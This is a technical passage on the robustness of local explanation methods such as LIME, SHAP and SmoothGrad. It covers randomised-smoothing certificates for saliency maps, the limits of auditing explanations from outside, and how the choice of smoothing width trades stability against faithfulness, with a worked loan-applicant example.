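A proved bound covers every neighbour in a stated range, while a search can miss the worst one. For example, Khan and colleagues prove a bound of 2√d · L for SHAP, where d is the number of features. With d = 4 and L = 0.5, two applicants 0.1 apart have explanations at most 0.2 apart. With 100 features, the limit for the same pair rises to 1. The bound for SmoothGrad and C-LIME doesn't depend on the number of features.

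These bounds require a limit on the model's steepness, which is hard to establish for a large network. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, avoid this requirement with randomised smoothing, a technique for defending classifiers against tampered inputs. It produces a certificate, which is a guarantee for one particular input. They had found that protecting a classifier's predictions wasn't enough to protect its gradient maps. When they attacked the maps of an ordinary digit classifier, 57.3% of the pixels in the top quarter stayed there. Training the classifier to resist attacks on its predictions raised this only to 58.5%.

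The certificate comes from a vote. One adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, explains each noisy copy and marks the highest-scoring pixels. Each pixel's vote share is the fraction p of copies in which it has a mark. The vote share is a smoothed function with values between 0 and 1, so the earlier limit of 1/σ on changes in Ψ⁻¹ applies, with Ψ again the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. If the image moves by a distance r, the vote share is therefore at least

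Ψ(Ψ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σΨ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.15 and a vote share of 0.9, the radius is 0.15 × 1.28 = 0.19. No change to the image smaller than this can reverse the majority. The argument holds for any network and any explanation method.

Levine and colleagues certify how many of the K highest-scoring pixels must remain among the top K. At least i of them remain after any change of size ρ if

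Ψ⁻¹(i-th largest share) − Ψ⁻¹((2K − i)-th largest share) ≥ 2ρ/σ.

The factor of 2 is needed because one pixel's share can fall while another's rises. For K = 10 and i = 8, the test compares the 8th- and 12th-ranked pixels. If their shares are 0.9 and 0.6 and σ = 0.15, at least eight of the top ten pixels stay in the top ten for any change up to 0.077.

This calculation uses exact shares, but in practice they have to be estimated. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values and the 50 noisy copies usual for SmoothGrad, the margin of error that covers all the values at once is 0.395, so two shares would have to differ by at least 0.79 for the certificate to guarantee anything. With 8,192 copies, the margin is 0.031. Even then, ordinary SmoothGrad, with its gradients rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, gave no useful certificate, but replacing each gradient map with marks for its top pixels before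 averaging did give one.

### Certificates for single pixels

A guarantee about the number of unchanged pixels doesn't identify them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore certify each pixel separately. A pixel is "important" if it is in the top K% in more than a share τ of noisy copies, and "unimportant" if it is outside the top K% in more than a share τ. Otherwise the method abstains. Every certified pixel has the same radius,

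R = σΨ⁻¹(τ).

With the default settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. The paper states that a certified label stays the same within this radius, but the vote argument supports only the slightly weaker claim that the label can't change to the opposite one. The method could still abstain. For example, a pixel's vote share could fall from 0.76 to about 0.52 at the edge of the radius, which is still a majority but is below the 0.75 needed for a certificate.

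They used 100 noisy copies and an allowed error probability of 0.001. For a single pixel, at least 89 of the copies then have to agree to show that the true share is above 0.75. When they raised τ from 0.75 to 0.95, the share of certified pixels dropped to zero for every method. A pixel with a true share of 0.95 would get all 100 votes with probability 0.006, which is above the allowed 0.001, so even a unanimous vote isn't enough evidence. At least 135 copies would be needed for a single pixel, and more to cover all the pixels at once.

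A radius of 0.10 is also very small for a photograph, because it measures the change to the whole image. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and all 150,528 change equally, each can change by only 0.00026, far less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. The certificate is based on explanations of noisy copies that are typically about 58 units from the original, or about 580 times the radius.

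Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs and five classifiers. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network, did best overall. When the methods scored input pixels directly, RISE had the most certified pixels and LRP the second most, while the other methods that work backwards through the network had almost none. RISE only needs to query the classifier, but it uses 6,000 masked images per explanation, so explaining 100 noisy copies of one photograph takes 600,000 queries.

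A certificate applies to the smoothed explanation and doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model. For example, when the researchers applied plain gradients to the network's last spatial layer, the maps had nearly the same grid pattern for every image, so nearly all their pixels were certified. To test whether the maps highlighted the right evidence, the researchers put four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important were in the photograph of the class being explained. The gradient maps did no better than chance. RISE, LRP and Occlusion were close to perfect when only the top 10% of pixels counted as important.

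### What an outside auditor can verify

All of these tests assume that the tester can choose inputs and run the explainer again. A rejected loan applicant can't do that, and a group of applicants has only the decisions and explanations the bank sent them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether such a group could detect made-up explanations by pooling what they know.

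An explanation here consists of a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that should match the bank's decisions there. The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the classifier and the bank disagree. If the classifier approves everyone in a region, and the bank rejects 2 of the 50 people in it, the loss is 0.04. The auditor chooses a limit on acceptable loss, such as 0.1, and tries to estimate how many applicants have explanations whose loss reaches or exceeds it.

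To estimate the loss, the auditor needs several people in the same region, who are hard to find when there are many features. Suppose the bank uses 20 independent features, and for each feature the region includes the half of all applicants closest to the person whose decision is being explained. The region then contains only about one applicant in a million (1/2²⁰), even though it is wide in each feature. Auditing is feasible when regions are large, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of applicants required grows as the regions shrink. They conclude that auditing is practically impossible in typical high-dimensional cases if the auditor sees only decisions and explanations.

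The auditor is limited mainly because it can't choose the inputs. With query access, it could generate as many points inside a region as needed, although artificial points may not represent real applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend a third-party auditor with more access to the model, possibly including its parameters or training data. Their framework doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't specify a region.

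Pooling explanations reveals little about robustness either. The group can compare applicants with similar finances, but with only one explanation per applicant, they can't tell noise from the random seed apart from a real difference in the model's behaviour. A low local loss also doesn't make an explanation useful, because an explanation can have zero loss over a region that doesn't reach the cut-off and still not show why the bank approved the applicant.

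## How wide should the smoothing be, and what does robustness cost in faithfulness?

A wider neighbourhood usually makes an explanation steadier, but the smoothed function then differs more from the model. The step function shows both effects. The applicant's margin is 0.5, the cut-off is 0 and the model's output is 1. The table gives C-LIME's slope with unlimited samples, the gap between the model's output and the smoothed output, and the fastest rate at which the slope changes from one applicant to the next. This rate is 0.242/σ².

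| σ | Slope at 0.5 | Gap between true and smoothed output | Fastest change of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.484 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.216 | 0.023 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.000015 | 0.0000003 | 24 |

At σ = 1, applicants with margins of 0.1 and 0.2 get nearly the same explanation, with slopes of 0.397 and 0.391. But the smoothed function gives the applicant at 0.5 an approval probability of only 0.69, while the bank approves them outright. At σ = 0.1, the smoothed output matches the bank's decision almost exactly, but the slopes at 0.1 and 0.2 are 2.42 and 0.54, and the applicant at 0.5 gets practically no explanation. About three in ten million of that applicant's noisy copies fall below the cut-off, so with 5,000 samples C-LIME returns a slope of exactly zero in all but about one run in 700.

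For a step function, the smoothed slope at a point is largest when σ equals the point's distance from the cut-off. The width that best shows that x matters is therefore 0.5 for this applicant, whose margin is 0.5, and 3 for an applicant whose margin is 3.

### Why LIME fails in a narrow neighbourhood

LIME can assign every feature a coefficient of zero even when the model has a useful slope. Gaudel and colleagues explained a random forest trained on wine data, with binning turned off. For one wine, every coefficient was zero at width σ = 0.1. Some coefficients were nonzero at σ = 0.75 and σ = 100, but the features ranked in a different order at these two widths.

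This happens because LIME draws its perturbations without regard to σ and applies the kernel afterwards. As σ shrinks, the unaltered image gets nearly all the weight, and one point isn't enough to estimate a slope. GLIME-Binomial doesn't solve this, because at small σ nearly all its samples are the unaltered image.

Gaudel and colleagues' fix, s-LIME, draws equally weighted samples from a neighbourhood of width σ and allows features to be partly present. For an image, it multiplies the brightness of each superpixel by a random number between 1 − σ and 1, so at σ = 0.1 every superpixel keeps at least 90% of its brightness. For a table, it adds Gaussian noise, so it is equivalent to C-LIME with a limit on the number of features. Without that limit, its coefficients approach the gradient as σ shrinks, if the gradient exists. The method doesn't work for text, because words can't be partly present.

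On a neural network trained on diabetes data, s-LIME had an average R² of 0.97 and LIME 0.72. Each method used its own samples and its own best σ, which favours s-LIME because a smooth model is nearly linear in a small enough region. A fairer test used models whose important features are known. For a logistic regression on COMPAS, s-LIME found all the important features and LIME found 52%. For decision trees on COMPAS and the diabetes data, the two methods scored almost the same. A tree's gradient is zero, so s-LIME returns zeros in a narrow neighbourhood. Gaudel and colleagues therefore advise a wider σ or a rule-based explanation.

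They also found that the best σ can vary between inputs to the same model. For a neural network that classified stars by their changing brightness, R² peaked at σ = 0.0001 for one star, 0.003 for another and 0.02 for a third. For a logistic regression on the same data, the same σ was best for all three.

### Halving the bandwidth on credit data

*Regional Explanations* tested LIME's sensitivity to the bandwidth on 1,000 German credit records with 20 features. The researchers trained a random forest on 80% of the records and used LIME to explain the rest, first with the bandwidth set to the median distance between pairs of records, a common choice for kernels, and then with half that bandwidth. Halving the bandwidth changed the sign of one coefficient in five.

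Halving σ reduces the kernel weight of a point at the median distance from 0.37 to 0.018, though the paper describes this as a slight change of bandwidth. The paper reports no second run at the same bandwidth, so some of the sign changes may come from the random seed, especially for coefficients close to zero. Even so, an applicant who learns that a longer loan counted in their favour would want to know whether changing one setting would have given the opposite answer.

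The paper's alternative, R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), has no bandwidth. For each feature of every record, it measures how much worse the prediction becomes when a model is used without that feature. It then clusters records with similar lists of these losses and averages the losses within each cluster. A new applicant gets the average losses of the nearest cluster.

To test it, the researchers used a function that equals X₁ + X₂ when a sixth feature is zero or negative, and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. They ignored the sixth feature and checked whether each method's two top-ranked features were the two being added. R-LOCO was right 97% of the time and LIME 53%. On a harder function with interactions, the figures were 67% and 44%.

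The first result reflects LIME's default settings more than local regression itself. When the sixth feature is negative, C-LIME's slope for X₁ and X₂ is the share of noisy copies in which that feature stays negative, and its slope for X₃ and X₄ is the remaining share. The first share is more than half at any σ, so with unlimited samples C-LIME would always rank the correct pair first. The width σ affects only how large the other pair's slope is. When the sixth feature is −0.5, that slope is 0.31 at σ = 1 and almost zero at σ = 0.1.

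R-LOCO also loses some detail. In the running example, if half of all applicants are above the cut-off, a model without the margin can only predict 0.5 for everyone. R-LOCO therefore gives the margin the maximum score of 1 for every applicant, whether they are just above the cut-off or far below it. This shows that the margin matters, but not in which direction. The method can also fail to separate two regions where a feature has opposite effects of equal size. The researchers propose to fix this by adding signed differences to the lists before clustering.

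### Is a steadier explanation less faithful?

The answer depends on how one measures faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, judge an explanation by how well it predicts the effect of changing the input. If e(x) is the list of scores and I is a random change, then

infidelity = E[(I·e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

For the applicant at 0.5, a slope of 0.352 predicts that lowering the margin by 1 will lower the output by 0.352. The output actually falls by 1, so the squared error for this change is 0.42. Yeh and colleagues measure sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation within a fixed distance of the input.

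They prove that an average of explanations over a neighbourhood is at most as sensitive as the individual explanations are on average. For infidelity, they prove that

infidelity of the averaged explanation ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the individual explanations.

C₁ is small when the model responds to a change in nearly the same way throughout the neighbourhood but the explanations vary a lot. C₂ is small when the errors of the individual explanations cancel out. With C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.625, so averaging is guaranteed to reduce infidelity below the neighbourhood's average. The theorem as printed allows C₁ up to 0.71, but the bound is meaningful only below 0.25, because above that the factor is negative and infidelity can't be negative.

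An example in their appendix shows the kind of model that benefits from wide smoothing. Its output depends on two features, a and b, and its gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the gradient gives b no influence, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a very wide region gives each feature a slope of about 0.5, which correctly predicts the rise of 2.

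In experiments on handwritten digits, averaging the gradient over 200 nearby images reduced sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with the gradient multiplied by the input, averaging reduced infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94 but left sensitivity at 1.15. Widening the neighbourhood on the digits from a radius of 0.1 to 2.0 kept lowering sensitivity, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

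In one test, 16 people had to judge from an explanation whether a model relied on a picture or its caption. Smoothing reduced the gradient's infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38, but this was of little practical help, as people's accuracy rose only from 47% to 50%.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, emphasise the loss of faithfulness. They prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust explanations without losing faithfulness. For other models, they prove that combining the model with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust, but argue that the explanations may become less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad and argue that it applies to any model. How much faithfulness is lost depends on the model, however, and a linear model loses none because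 smoothing doesn't change its slope.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, give a formula for the cost. They define the fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed gradient and the plain one, and prove that it is at most

Λσ√m,

where m is the number of input values and Λ limits how fast the gradient can change. The bound therefore doesn't cover models with kinks or jumps. It can also be pessimistic for narrow smoothing. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the error is 3σ², so halving σ reduces the error to a quarter while the bound only halves.

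In return, SmoothGrad's maps depend less on the training data. Ye and Farnia's bound on the effect of replacing one training example falls as σ grows, although doubling σ at most halves it. When they trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet, the networks' SmoothGrad maps for the same image were more alike than their plain gradient maps.

If faithfulness is measured against the plain gradient, the step's gradient of zero is perfectly faithful by definition, while C-LIME's slope of 0.352 has an error of 0.352, even though it shows that x matters. With Yeh and colleagues' measure, the result depends on the size of the changes, which in the table are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 or 0.1.

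| Explanation at 0.5 | Slope | Infidelity for changes of about 1 | Infidelity for changes of about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.309 | 0.0000003 |
| C-LIME, σ = 1 | 0.352 | 0.185 | 0.0012 |
| C-LIME, σ = 10 | 0.040 | 0.282 | 0.000016 |

Smoothing with σ = 1 makes the explanation more faithful for changes that often cross the cut-off, and less faithful for changes that almost never do. So smoothing can improve or reduce faithfulness for the same model and input, depending on which changes are considered.

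### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each simple model has a largest loss over all inputs, and we let d be the smallest of these losses. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest loss is at least d in some other neighbourhood. This is because every simple model has a loss of at least d on some input, and we can choose a neighbourhood that includes that input.

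For the step, with straight lines and squared error, d is 0.25, which a horizontal line at 0.5 achieves. A horizontal line at 1 fits perfectly between 0.2 and 0.8, but its loss is 1 for every rejected applicant. The theorem is trivial if the black box is linear, because d is then zero and the same line is right everywhere. It also guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, which may not be one anyone cares about.

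Han and colleagues' experiment shows that the problem also arises in ordinary tests. They explained 100 predictions of a life-expectancy network, altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how little the prediction changed. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion were among the best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best. The way a benchmark alters the inputs can therefore favour one family of methods.

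### Ways of choosing σ

One option is to choose the σ whose explanations best match the model on held-out points. Han and colleagues recommend dividing the perturbations into training, validation and test sets and tuning a method's settings on the validation set. As far as they know, no implementation of LIME does this. Gaudel and colleagues found that R² was a good guide on the star data, where it peaked at about the σ whose explanations best covered the parts of the series that the model used.

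For the step, however, the choice of width depends on how one measures agreement. The table shows C-LIME's fit at x = 0.5 on fresh points from its own neighbourhood.

| σ | R² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000008 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.091 |

R² is best at the widest available neighbourhood and mean squared error at the narrowest, and neither has an optimum in between. The Parzen window's label-matching rule has a similar weakness, because widths that give very different slopes can match the labels equally well.

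Testing every candidate on the same fixed neighbourhood removes this conflict, but the result then depends on the width chosen for that neighbourhood. With unlimited samples, the line with the smallest squared error over a Gaussian neighbourhood is the one C-LIME fits with that neighbourhood's σ, so the test returns the width the tester put in. Held-out points are therefore useful for comparing methods or sample sizes within a chosen neighbourhood, but not for choosing the neighbourhood.

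A second option is to start from a robustness target. Suppose the bank wants the slopes of any two applicants 0.1 apart to differ by at most 0.05. For outputs between 0 and 1, the slope of the smoothed function changes by at most 0.48/σ² per unit, so σ has to be at least 0.98. A target radius for the voting certificates also sets a minimum σ, since the radius is proportional to σ. Choosing the smallest σ that meets the target avoids unnecessary smoothing. But the calculation doesn't measure fidelity, and at σ = 0.98 the smoothed output for the applicant at 0.5 is 0.31 below the bank's decision. Other guarantees, such as Koriche and colleagues' bound on relevance error, favour narrow neighbourhoods.

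The third option is to set σ to the known measurement error, which gives it a meaning outside the method. Suppose the bank estimates each applicant's margin from documents, and the true margin is normally distributed around the estimate with a standard deviation of 0.25. The smoothed output of 0.977 is then the probability that the bank would still approve this applicant if it knew the true margin. The gap of 0.023, previously an approximation error, is now the chance that the bank would reverse its decision. Each feature can have its own σ, so a rough income estimate can get more noise than an exact debt figure.

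This option works only if the errors are known and large enough to matter. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is 0.000015. This correctly shows that measurement error is unlikely to change the decision, but the applicant can't learn from it what the decision was based on. A Gaussian is also the wrong description of the error if it produces impossible values, such as a negative number of years in a job.

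The last option is to report the explanation at several widths. For the applicant at 0.5, the slope is almost zero at σ = 0.1, peaks near σ = 0.5 and falls to 0.040 at σ = 10. It stays positive throughout, so the direction doesn't depend on σ, and the σ at which it peaks shows roughly how far away the cut-off is. On the German credit data, reporting both bandwidths would have shown which coefficients changed sign.

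Each width usually needs its own queries, because reweighting samples drawn at the widest σ for use at narrower ones works only with few features. With one feature, halving σ by reweighting leaves the equivalent of two thirds of the samples, but with 20 features it leaves the equivalent of about one sample in 4,000.

Of these options, measurement error is the best basis for σ when the question is whether correcting the file would change the decision. If the user is interested in a specific range of changes, such as the amount of debt an applicant could repay within a year, that range should set the width. If neither applies, a single σ is hard to justify, and using several widths is more informative. If the sign changes between widths, the explanation should report both signs, since both can be correct, as they are for the applicant whose approval score has already passed its peak.
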